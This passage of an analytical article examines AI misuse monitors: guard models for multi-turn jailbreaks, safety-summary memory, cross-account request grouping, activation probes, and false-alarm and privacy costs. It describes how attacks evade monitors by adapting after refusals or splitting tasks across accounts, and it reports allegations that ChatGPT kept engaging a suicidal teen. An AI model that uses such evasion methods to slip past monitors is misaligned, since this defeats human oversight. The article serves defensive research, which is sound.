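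Whether these flags are false alarms depends on their purpose. A flag that stops the agent accomplishes nothing, since the agent was about to refuse anyway. A flag that sends the account to a human reviewer may be useful, because the user was trying to do something harmful. Even then, a team that can review only a limited number of cases would spend part of its time on attempts that had already failed.

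The action monitor still usually scored the harmful trace above a refused copy (AUC 0.83, compared with 0.59 for the full-history monitor). Its high flag rate came mainly from its threshold, which the researchers had set using ordinary tasks without harmful requests. Setting the threshold on traffic that includes refusals could reduce these flags, but the monitor would also miss more harmful traces.

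### Adapting a guard model to the whole conversation

Pramod and colleagues' main tests used fixed traces, so no attacker could respond to the monitor. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) tested defences against seven automated multi-turn attacks, most of which adjusted their approach when the model refused. The target was Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old chat model.

One of the defences was Llama Guard 3, a predecessor of the guard in the other studies. The researchers didn't retrain it, but after each reply they gave it the full conversation and prompted it to consider where the user's requests were heading. If it labelled the reply unsafe, the system replaced the reply with a refusal.

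The guard reduced the attacks' average success rate only moderately, from 74.9% without any defence to 55.1%. Its effect varied widely between attacks. It cut the success rate of one from 81% to 26% but barely affected two others, which still succeeded about nine times in ten. No version of the guard read only the latest exchange, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from reading the conversation history.

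For the defence that gives *TRACE* its name, Miah and colleagues trained the chat model itself, rather than a separate monitor, to write a short assessment before every reply. The model lists signs of manipulation in the conversation, makes the best case that the user means well and the best case that the user doesn't, and rates how plausible each is. It then gives the conversation a risk score from 1 to 5, which determines whether it answers fully, answers without the risky details or declines.

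With this training, average attack success fell to 14.5%. The model still fully answered 93.3% of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests, about the same as before. STAIR, another method that trains a model to reason about safety, had an attack success rate of 31.4%, and its model fully answered only 53.1% of those harmless requests.

The model's assessments did change as the attacks progressed. It noted a sign of manipulation in 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns, but almost never noted one in harmless conversations.

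But reading the history can't account for the whole improvement. Miah and colleagues also tested the model against a single-message attack, which leaves no earlier conversation to read. Within three attempts, that attack succeeded against 67.5% of targets before training and 11.7% after. Learning to assess a request before answering evidently helped by itself. To isolate the effect of reading the history, the researchers would have to train two models identically, except that only one could use the earlier turns in its assessment.

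## What if the evidence is spread over weeks or several accounts?

A monitor that reads only one conversation at a time can't see earlier evidence once the user starts a new chat or opens another account. The woman who takes warfarin might mention it in March and ask about her sore back in a new chat in April. To connect the two, a monitor needs memory. In May 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that carries notes about a user from chat to chat, and university researchers published another that compares requests from different accounts. Each did better than a system without memory in its developers' own tests, which used simulated conversations.

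### Warning signs over weeks

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones, where parts of the model's safety training could degrade. ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned intent, but many messages later give an answer that its training was meant to prevent. OpenAI also said that its classifiers had missed some content they should have blocked, usually because they underestimated its severity, and that it was adjusting the thresholds.

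A chat model drifting and a classifier scoring too low are different failures, and a good classifier could partly make up for a drifting model. OpenAI gave no figures for how often either happened.

That same month, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), calls it the first wrongful death suit against the company. In a passage of the complaint quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, the family alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The family also alleges that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week, and that ChatGPT kept engaging with Adam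 throughout.

If those figures are right, a classifier that scored single messages did find signs of danger. A threshold of 0.9 would have flagged 23 messages, which is already a lot for one user, and a threshold of 0.5 would have flagged 181. The complaint therefore describes a failure to act on flags more than a failure to detect harm. The system would have needed a memory of earlier messages only to detect the rise from week to week.

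Counting a user's flags is an easy way to give a monitor that memory. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages and a user sends 200 a week. Chance alone would produce about two flags a week and almost never 20. But a novelist writing about a suicidal character or a nurse who works with patients in crisis could easily reach 20. A high count is a reason to read the conversations closely, and it can't replace doing so.

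The family's figures are allegations. In its November 2025 court reply, OpenAI called the death a tragedy and denied that ChatGPT had caused it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgment on this and similar cases until the facts emerge in court.

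Both sides' accounts of the messages could be true. A chatbot can refer someone to help 100 times and still answer badly at other times. Fortune (2025) reports the family's allegation that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often didn't.

The Raines' suit is still pending. It is one of 12 suits against OpenAI that a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate in February 2026, as MLex reported in *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). By December 1, 2026, the group had grown to 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product, which would subject OpenAI to strict product liability, or a service, as the company argues. No court appears to have ruled on whether the Raines' account of the flagged messages is accurate.

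### Notes carried from one chat to the next

*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes OpenAI's memory of "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about things a user said earlier that could matter in a rare, high-risk situation. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, which the announcement doesn't specify, and uses them only when they bear on a serious safety concern. Psychiatrists and psychologists helped the company decide when to write a summary, how much earlier context to consider, and how long to consider it.

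Suppose a man tells ChatGPT that he wants to hurt a former colleague. A week later, in a new chat, he asks what time the offices on a certain street close. The question is ordinary, so ChatGPT would answer it unless it had a note about the earlier threat, which would let it decline or try to calm him down.

A note has an advantage over a count of flags because it records what the danger was. If the same man asked for a soup recipe instead, a high count would make that request look just as suspicious as the one about the offices. A model given the note "threatened a former colleague" can treat the recipe request as unrelated to the threat.

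The summaries cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, although OpenAI says it may extend the method to areas such as biology and cybersecurity. They would not help the woman who takes warfarin, or the users in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study who received health advice that looked risky only when read alongside their earlier conversations.

### What the reported gains measure

OpenAI tested the changes on conversations designed to imitate high-risk situations and counted how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response. It reported these improvements:

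| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---:|---:|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

The comparison is presumably with ChatGPT before the changes. But OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates and doesn't say whether 50% is a relative increase or a rise of 50 percentage points. If ChatGPT had responded safely 40% of the time, a relative increase of 50% would bring that to 60%, while a rise of 50 points would bring it to 90%.

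The 50% still limits how good the earlier version can have been. Let *b* be the earlier rate of safe responses. The new rate can't exceed 100%, so

- 1.5*b* ≤ 1, and *b* is at most 67%, if the increase is relative;
- *b* + 0.5 ≤ 1, and *b* is at most 50%, if it is in percentage points.

On either reading, the earlier version failed to give the intended response in at least a third of the long conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI deliberately made these tests difficult, so the failure rate in ordinary use was probably much lower.

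All four figures describe ChatGPT's replies, not the output of a separate classifier, so they aren't comparable with a monitor's recall. They also combine the effects of two changes, because OpenAI both trained ChatGPT to use context better and gave it the summaries. A single long conversation needs no summary of an earlier one, so the training probably explains most or all of the 50% and 16% gains. For the tests across several conversations, OpenAI doesn't report how the newly trained model would have done without the summaries.

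The company also had the summaries graded. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters more because a mistake in a summary can affect every later conversation that uses it. If the scale starts at 1, an average of 4.34 could mean that about two-thirds of the summaries scored 4 and the rest 5, or that about one in six scored 1 and the rest 5.

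In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries. This suggests that the summaries don't spoil ordinary use, but it doesn't measure the false positive rate. OpenAI doesn't report separate results for users who have a summary on file and then ask something innocent, though they are the most likely to get an overcautious answer.

### From one account to many

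OpenAI says the summaries link separate conversations but doesn't mention linking separate accounts. People under suspicion can open new ones. In lawsuits over a shooting, Edelson PC alleges that the shooter created a second account and continued the same conversations there, and that OpenAI did nothing. According to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), when OpenAI bans someone, it may also ban that person's other accounts and try to stop new ones, but it first has to find a reason to ban one of them.

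Someone who divides a harmful task among several accounts from the start may never raise suspicion, because each step can look harmless alone, as Kothamasu and colleagues found. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 case in which attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty targets by giving it small, innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic later identified the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions.

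Brown and colleagues designed a monitor to do this while the requests are still arriving. It works as follows:

1. An ordinary monitor reads the request, together with its own conversation, and scores how suspicious it is from 0 to 1.
2. Another model turns the same text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. The system compares it with the average embedding of each existing group of requests. The new request joins the closest group, or starts its own if none is close enough.
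3. The system stores the request and its score with the group, leaving out duplicates.
4. A language model reviews the request if its own score is fairly high or if the group has collected enough suspicious requests from other sessions. It reads the request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones in the group, then allows or refuses it.

The second step is fast because it compares each request with groups rather than with every earlier conversation. If *e* is the new request's embedding and *c*ⱼ is the average embedding of group *j*, the closest group is the one with the largest inner product ⟨*e*, *c*ⱼ⟩. If that product is below a set value, the request starts a new group.

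To decide whether a group has collected enough evidence, the system adds its *k* highest scores:

*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₖ > *θ*

It also requires *k* earlier requests to have scored above some minimum. Suppose *k* is 4, *θ* is 2 and the minimum is 0.4. Four requests from different accounts score 0.6, 0.55, 0.5 and 0.45. A monitor that refused only requests above 0.8 would pass all of them. Here, all four exceed the minimum and their sum, 2.1, exceeds *θ*, so the next request in the group goes to the language model.

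This sum adds up separate scores, so it can't reflect how the requests fit together. It only triggers a review, in which a model reads the requests side by side and makes the judgment.

### How well the grouping works

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on 50 simulated attacks, each a cybersecurity exercise divided among several accounts. They mixed these into harmless conversations, mostly with coding agents, and compared the monitor with an ordinary one that used the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini, but read one conversation at a time. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

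| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 10 | One conversation | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Grouped requests | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Grouped requests | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One conversation | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Grouped requests | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The last two rows show the benefit of grouping most clearly. Catching 85% of the attacks would mean refusing a request in about 2,450 of the 27,200 harmless conversations (9%) without grouping and 1,170 (4.3%) with it. Both rates are far too high for a product. By comparison, Anthropic's exchange classifier refused 0.038% of production traffic.

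The ordinary monitor did surprisingly well, given that the attacks were designed to evade it. Like Pramod and colleagues' current-message monitor, it had several chances to flag each attack. In a separate test in the same paper, it caught only about 20% of attacks spread over accounts, so its performance evidently depends a lot on the set-up and the threshold.

Grouping also led to detection about 30% earlier, with attackers completing 25.4 harmful steps before detection instead of 37.2. Some of that difference may come from missing fewer attacks rather than catching them sooner, because the measure counts a missed attack at its full length. In this comparison, the grouping monitor caught 85.0% of attacks and the ordinary one caught 68.3%.

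The added delay was negligible for about 99% of requests. The rest took longer, mainly because they went to the language model for review.

Brown and colleagues report that the advantage of grouping narrows as harmless traffic grows. Their recall figures only partly support this, because grouping added 6 to 12 percentage points with ten harmless conversations per harmful one and about 11 points with 100, though at different false positive rates. The grouping monitor itself more clearly did worse with more traffic. With ten harmless conversations per harmful one, it caught up to 87.2% of attacks while refusing requests in at most 3.09% of the harmless conversations. With 100, it caught 85.0% of attacks while refusing requests in 4.30% of the harmless conversations.

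One possible reason is the rule for adding scores. Suppose 1% of harmless requests get a moderately suspicious score and a group needs five of those to trigger a review. A group of 100 harmless requests then has about a 0.3% chance of triggering one, while a group of 1,000 has a 97% chance. So a group on a popular subject can trigger a review just because many people are asking about it. The language model can still allow those requests, but it has more of them to judge, and harmless requests can displace parts of a real attack from the few that it reads.

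A large service probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. A developer could raise the limits or divide busy subjects into smaller groups, but either change would make it easier to miss an attack that leaves only a few traces.

### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six red-teamers attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months. They could see its scores and groups, and they made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user IDs. They found that related requests could land in neighbouring groups, which delayed the review. Brown and colleagues therefore had the monitor consider several nearby groups together.

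Another problem was that ambiguous requests could stay in a group's memory too long and make harmless later requests look suspicious. The researchers reduced this by removing duplicates and showing the language model only the most suspicious entries.

The monitor also unexpectedly caught ordinary jailbreaks, including ones that didn't divide a task, because people working on a jailbreak tend to try variations of it under different accounts. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Additional text in the current conversation helped only up to about 8,000 tokens.

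That benefit may be smaller outside the exercise. Six people making 100,000 attempts will repeat themselves often, which gives the monitor many similar requests to group. There are far fewer to group when someone arrives with a finished jailbreak and uses it once. Brown and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker who works hard to disguise the pieces can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

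### What each memory can wrongly join

Safety summaries link conversations by user, while Brown and colleagues' monitor links requests by similarity. This difference determines most of what each method can detect and which users it can wrongly flag.

| | Safety summaries | Grouped requests |
|---|---|---|
| What the system keeps | Short factual notes | Group averages, scores and suspicious conversations |
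| Whom it links | One user at different times | Any users with similar requests |
| What it changes | How ChatGPT replies | Whether a request goes ahead |
| What it can wrongly join | An old or mistaken note and an innocent question | Strangers doing similar work |
| What it can miss | The same person on another account | Related requests that look different |

A summary can be wrong about the person or out of date. If a parent and a teenager share an account, a summary about one could affect the answers the other gets. A model might record a fictional character's plans as the writer's own. Someone who was in danger in the spring may be well by the summer, which is a good reason to delete summaries after a while. But a short time limit also deletes evidence of a crisis that develops slowly.

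Grouping requests across accounts can make one person's treatment depend on what other people do. Suppose 30 students on a computer security course work on the same exercise from their own accounts. Their requests are similar and moderately suspicious, much like the pieces of one attack split across accounts. The monitor might refuse one student's request because of what the other 29 asked, and she would have no way of knowing why.

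We can learn little about such a class from the published false positive rates. Brown and colleagues counted exploitation exercises as forbidden, and their harmless traffic came from general coding and web tasks. A better test would include many unrelated people doing legitimate security work on the same subject.

Grouping by resemblance would also fail to help the woman on warfarin, even if its policy covered medical advice. Her March question about foods and her April question about a sore back have little in common except that she asked both. A system that kept notes on each user's medicines could easily connect them.

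Some cases might escape both kinds of memory. The man who wants to follow a woman home could use three separate accounts to ask about her workplace, the gyms nearby and their evening classes. Notes kept under one account would not cover the other two. Grouping might not connect the questions either, because the question about gyms resembles thousands of other gym questions more than it resembles the one about her workplace.

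## What does each design cost?

A monitor that reads more of a conversation needs more computing, but good engineering removes most of the increase. Anthropic's probe-led system checks replies in context and adds only about 1% to the computing needed to run the chat model. False alarms and loss of privacy are harder to reduce, and both can grow as a company checks and keeps more text.

### Counting the tokens

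In a conversation of 20 exchanges where every message is 150 tokens long, a per-message monitor reads each of the 40 messages once, for a total of 6,000 tokens. A pairwise monitor that scores each finished exchange once also reads 6,000. If it also scores each prompt before the reply begins, it reads the prompts twice, for a total of 9,000.

A whole-conversation monitor that starts again from the top after every exchange reads 300 tokens the first time, 600 the second and 6,000 the last:

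300 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 300 × 210 = 63,000.

That is 10.5 times as much as reading each message once. For *n* exchanges the ratio is (*n* + 1)/2, so a conversation of 100 exchanges would require about 50 times as much reading.

Checking replies while the model is still writing them multiplies the work again. If the monitor reread everything after each prompt and then after every 25 tokens of the reply, it would read 430,500 tokens in the same conversation. Anthropic's exchange classifier avoids this rereading by caching.

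A language model computes a set of numbers for each token it reads and uses them to interpret later tokens. If the system caches those numbers, the monitor has to process only the new text when the next message arrives. With perfect caching, the monitor would process 6,000 tokens in this example, however often it produced a score.

Real systems may fall short of that ideal. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) assumes 85% reuse in estimating the cost of language-model monitors. At that rate, the 63,000 tokens would fall to 9,450.

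Even with caching, the monitor must compare each new token with all the earlier ones. In the example, that makes about 18 million token pairs, compared with 450,000 for a monitor that reads each message alone. These comparisons are a small part of the work in a short conversation, but they matter more in long sessions with AI agents. The median conversation in Alfano and colleagues' data had about 19,000 tokens, and the longest had 221,000.

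The stored numbers also take up memory on expensive chips. The system may have deleted these numbers if the user comes back the next day, in which case the monitor has to read the conversation again. A cache works only while the beginning of the text stays the same, so a monitor that puts an updated summary at the top has to reprocess everything after it.

### Throwing most of the text away

Shortening the conversation before classifying it also saves computation. In *Defensive M2S* (M2S means "multi-turn to single-turn"), Kim (2026) trained guard models to label a single list containing only the user's messages. The main test was SafeDialBench, a set of 2,037 multi-turn jailbreak attempts.

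The best result came from Qwen3Guard with a hyphen in front of each message. The average conversation shrank from 3,231 tokens to 173, and recall was 93.8%, compared with 54.9% for a version trained on full conversations. The other combinations did much worse:

| Recall | Full conversation | Hyphens | Numbers | Python-style code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% | 17.2% |
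| Nemotron Safety Guard | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% | 30.6% |

Replacing the list's hyphens with numbers lowered Qwen3Guard's score by 60 percentage points, although the words stayed the same. A classifier that had learned to recognise harmful requests shouldn't be so sensitive to punctuation. The 93.8% figure also comes from training runs with different random seeds from all the others, which makes the comparison less reliable.

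Kim reports no false positive rate for SafeDialBench. Without one, the recall is hard to interpret, because a monitor that flagged every conversation would score 100%. Kim measured false positives on 93 harmless conversations, but only with Llama Guard and a single training run. The model wrongly flagged one or two of them, depending on the format. Even one flag in 93 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%. The high recall and the low false positive rate come from different models, so these results don't show that any one monitor achieved both.

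The method can't detect pair-dependent harm because it deletes the replies, which accounts for nearly all of its saving. When the camper asks about bringing the grill into the tent, the list is the same whether the model replies "Sure, good idea" or "No, the fumes could kill you." Kim acknowledges that the deleted replies may contain evidence, such as a model starting to comply with a harmful request. The method might still help find users whose own messages show a harmful plan. It would only halve the text in the 20-exchange example, where prompts and replies are equally long.

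### A cheap monitor in front of a costly one

Cunningham and colleagues continued to monitor replies but reduced the compute this required. They first used the two-stage cascade, then replaced its low-compute first classifier with an activation probe, which uses the chat model's internal activations. The table gives each system's compute use relative to the older system with two separate classifiers.

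| System | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| Separate classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe-led system | 3.5% | 0.050% |

These percentages compare the safeguards with one another. Anthropic says that its first published classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the chat model, and that the probe-led system would add about 1%.

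In the two-stage cascade, the first classifier costs about a third as much to run as the second and passes on about 10% of the traffic. If the second classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43.

This takes less than half the compute of sending everything to the second classifier. A flag from the first classifier only sends the exchange to the second, so the developer can set a low threshold without refusing many harmless requests. But the second classifier never receives a harmful exchange that the first one misses.

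The cascade design explains only part of the fall from 150% to 27.8%. Cunningham and colleagues also used newer classifiers and more efficient software, and the new second classifier alone used a third of the compute of the old exchange classifier. By then the first stage accounted for about 77% of the total compute, so further reductions had to come mainly from there.

### How an activation probe works

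For each token it reads or writes, a chat model computes thousands of numbers, its activations. A simple probe multiplies each of them by a learned weight and adds up the results:

*z*ₜ = *w* · *a*ₜ + *b*

Here *a*ₜ is the list of activations at token *t*, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. A standard function turns the score *z*ₜ into a probability of harm. A score of 0 becomes 50%, and higher scores give higher probabilities.

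The probe adds very little computation because it reuses activations the chat model has already computed. For a 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

In principle, a probe is also well suited to detecting harm that depends on both the prompt and the reply. The activations at each word of a reply depend on the prompt and the earlier conversation, so "Sure" after the grill question produces different activations from "Sure" after the question about sleeping bags. The probe still has to learn which differences matter, and Anthropic trained its probe to detect help with weapons rather than bad camping advice.

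A single token can get a high score by accident. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the scores over a window of *M* tokens:

*m*ₜ = (1/*M*) Σ *z*ₜ₋ₖ,

where the sum runs from *k* = 0 to *k* = *M* − 1. A window of about 16 tokens worked best. Suppose one token scores 8 and the 15 before it score −2. The single token would give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average is −1.4, which gives about 20%. In operation, the system uses a running average that favours recent tokens, because this requires it to store only one number.

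### Why a harmless opening must not inherit the label

Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to produce a score at every token. Suppose the grill question appears twice in the training data, once with "Sure, good idea" and the label 1, and once with "No, the fumes could kill you" and the label 0. If every token were given its exchange's label and weighted equally, the question would be labeled harmful half the time, so the best score for it would be 0.5.

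With a threshold of 0.4, the system would block the question before the model answered it. The score should stay low during the question and rise only if the reply agrees.

Cunningham and colleagues get this behaviour by giving more weight to tokens with high scores. The training process adjusts the probe to reduce the total penalty

*L* = Σ *w*ₜ × ℓ(*y*, *m*ₜ), with *w*ₜ = exp(*m*ₜ/*T*) / Σ exp(*m*ₛ/*T*).

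Here *y* is the label, ℓ is a penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the label, and *w*ₜ is now the weight of token *t*. The second sum runs over all the tokens *s* in the exchange. *T* controls how strongly the weights concentrate on high-scoring tokens, and the researchers set it to 1.

Suppose the question's tokens have an average score of −4 and the word "Sure" has a score of 3. "Sure" then gets e⁷, or about 1,100, times the weight of an average question token. The probe can score the question as harmless with almost no penalty, even though the exchange is labeled harmful. In a harmless exchange, the same rule puts most of the weight on the highest-scoring token, so training lowers the scores most likely to cause a false alarm. This is useful because a single flag can end the whole reply.

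The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teaming. Removing either the averaging or the weighting made it miss more attacks, and removing both made it miss the most. With both in place, it did better than the cascade's first classifier and almost as well as the second, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than either classifier.

The probe and the second classifier tended to make different mistakes, and combining their scores worked better than using either alone. In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier. The system then adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's and compares the total with a threshold.

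This system's saving was large, but it refused 0.050% of traffic, compared with 0.036% for the two-stage cascade. Anthropic's summary describes these as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper counts refusals among all queries, so some may have been correct.

### Other probes

To handle harmless openings, Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI had a language model divide each training conversation into chunks, such as one request or one action, and label each chunk separately. With these labels, their probe located the harmful part more accurately than it did with one label per conversation.

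Their probe also carries a small memory from token to token, so it can use earlier messages without needing more compute per token as the conversation grows. In a test on cyber misuse, it detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, while Kimi K3, a large language model reading the text, detected 72.7%. The researchers had set both thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a separate set. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because it had specialised training and Kimi K3 had only written instructions.

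Probes can fail when the text differs from their training data. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that probes trained on short texts did badly on long ones until the researchers changed the probes' design. They also paired a probe with a version of Gemini as the second classifier. The pair made fewer errors than Gemini alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. But their probes read only what the user sends, so these results don't establish the cost of judging replies.

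### How many flags are correct

Suppose one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, and a monitor has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%. Among a million exchanges, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 998,990 | 999,990 |

Only 9 of the 1,009 flags are correct, a precision of 0.9%. Perfect recall would raise precision to 1%. To make half of the flags correct, the developer would need to cut the false positive rate to about 0.0009%, more than a hundred times lower than it is now.

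The assumed rate of harm matters just as much, and nobody has measured it for pair-dependent harm. If one exchange in 1,000 were harmful, the same monitor would have a precision of 47%. At either rate, a careful second classifier can improve precision by clearing most of the false flags before anyone acts on them.

The false positive rate for a single check also understates how often users meet a false alarm. If a monitor checks a harmless conversation 20 times, and each check independently has a 0.1% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one is

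1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁰ ≈ 2.0%.

For a per-message monitor that checks all 40 messages, it would be 3.9%.

Checks within a conversation are rarely independent. A chemistry student whose first question triggers a flag will probably trigger more, so the false flags may fall in fewer conversations. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, shows that for any degree of dependence, *n* checks with a false positive rate of *p* each will flag between *p* and *np* of harmless conversations, which here is between 0.1% and 2%.

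A developer can avoid guessing by setting the threshold on whole conversations, as Alfano and colleagues did. When they tested their probe on 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the longest with about a million tokens, it flagged 18 (0.56%). Language models that scored each session as a whole flagged at most three. These models had fewer opportunities for a mistake, but they scored sessions only after they had finished, too late to stop anything during them.

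Very low false positive rates also take a lot of data to establish. According to Gao's formula, a developer needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to set a threshold that keeps the rate below 5% with 95% confidence. For 0.1%, the formula gives about 3,000. These numbers hold only if the cases resemble the traffic the monitor will receive.

A good AUC can't replace this kind of test. In one experiment, Gao tested a probe meant to predict whether an AI agent would obey instructions planted in the text it was reading. The probe had an AUC of 0.92, but with the threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. Thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 19% to 20%. Gao considers the test too small for a firm conclusion about the probe, but a developer who had looked only at the AUC would have expected a useful alarm.

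### Blocking now or reviewing later

A system that blocks harmful text has to hold back each part of the reply until the probe has scored it. Alfano and colleagues measured the delay with 64 people using the chat model at once. When the probe shared the model's four chips, the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, and the system produced 4.8% less text. Giving the probe a fifth chip reduced that loss to 0.6%. But the company would pay for 25% more chips, so output per chip would fall by about a fifth.

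A monitor can also run alongside the chat model without holding back any text. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents software that supports both arrangements. A probe on the main path can stop a reply before the next token, while one running alongside adds no delay but may flag the text after the user has read it.

For a probe on the main path, the developer must also decide what happens if the score is late. A "fail-open" system continues without the score, so it lets unchecked text through whenever the monitor breaks down. A "fail-closed" system stops, so every monitor breakdown causes an outage for users.

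Two of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models delay only suspicious replies. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an activation classifier can pause a reply while a separate reasoning model checks it and then releases or withholds it. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards can still inconvenience harmless users, and lets them retry a prompt on a less capable model.

Such mistakes can affect even basic questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade in Claude Fable 5, though the model later answered it normally.

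Reviewing conversations after they end avoids the delay. In the 20-exchange example, the monitor would read 6,000 tokens once, without needing a cache, and would have one chance of a false alarm instead of 20. It could also use everything the user said later. But a review that evening would come too late for the camper. Later review is more useful against misuse that continues for weeks, because the company can still close the account.

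A company can use both methods. With GPT-5.6, a user's behaviour can trigger an automated, and sometimes also a manual, review of that person's other conversations. A user loses an answer when the system wrongly blocks a reply, and some privacy when it wrongly sends a conversation to a reviewer. In the earlier example of a million exchanges, staff would have to read about 1,000 harmless exchanges to find nine harmful ones.

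### The privacy cost of a longer memory

A per-message monitor can delete its copy of a message as soon as it produces a score. A pairwise monitor has to keep the prompt until the reply is complete. A whole-conversation monitor needs the conversation, or a summary of it, for as long as the user might continue. Many chat products already store conversations so that users can reopen them. In those products, the monitor reduces privacy further mainly by creating new records, such as risk scores, and new reasons for staff to read the text. Safety summaries and monitors that compare accounts add records that outlast the conversation.

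Companies can learn about misuse without having staff read every suspicious conversation. An early example is Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, designed to find patterns across large numbers of conversations. In its research version, it works as follows:

1. A language model writes a short description of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private details.
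2. The system groups similar descriptions and discards any group with too few conversations or accounts.
3. Another model gives each remaining group a title and a summary, again without private details.
4. A final model checks the summaries and removes any that still contain private information.

Clio shows analysts groups of conversations but not the conversations themselves. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, or a twentieth of a cent each. In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category.

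Clio could find misuse that no single conversation revealed. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search keywords on the same topic. No conversation broke Anthropic's rules on its own, but an investigation showed that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic removed them. Clio also helped Anthropic find mistakes in its safety classifiers, which had wrongly flagged job application advice and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

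These safety investigations offered less privacy than the research version. Anthropic dropped the minimum group size and the final privacy check to identify people who broke its rules, and it restricted the results to a small number of staff. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, those staff can link the results to individual accounts.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't find rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse. Clio would probably miss the camper's exchange unless many people received the same bad advice. Tamkin and colleagues also advise against automatic penalties based only on Clio's groups, because a group can include people who did nothing wrong.

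Clio is still in use under the name Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups each studied about 250,000 conversations. The researchers received only grouped results. When grouped results reveal misuse, Anthropic passes the combined data to its safety team.

The descriptions of the groups can exaggerate harm. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a researcher asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however small. Anthropic recommends giving Claude the option of an answer such as "nothing notable". The same precaution would make sense for any language model that reviews ordinary conversations for harm.

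How well the system protects privacy is disputed. For the pilot, Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the published results, and the team failed. But the team did link one group to a particular open-source project, so Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group sizes.

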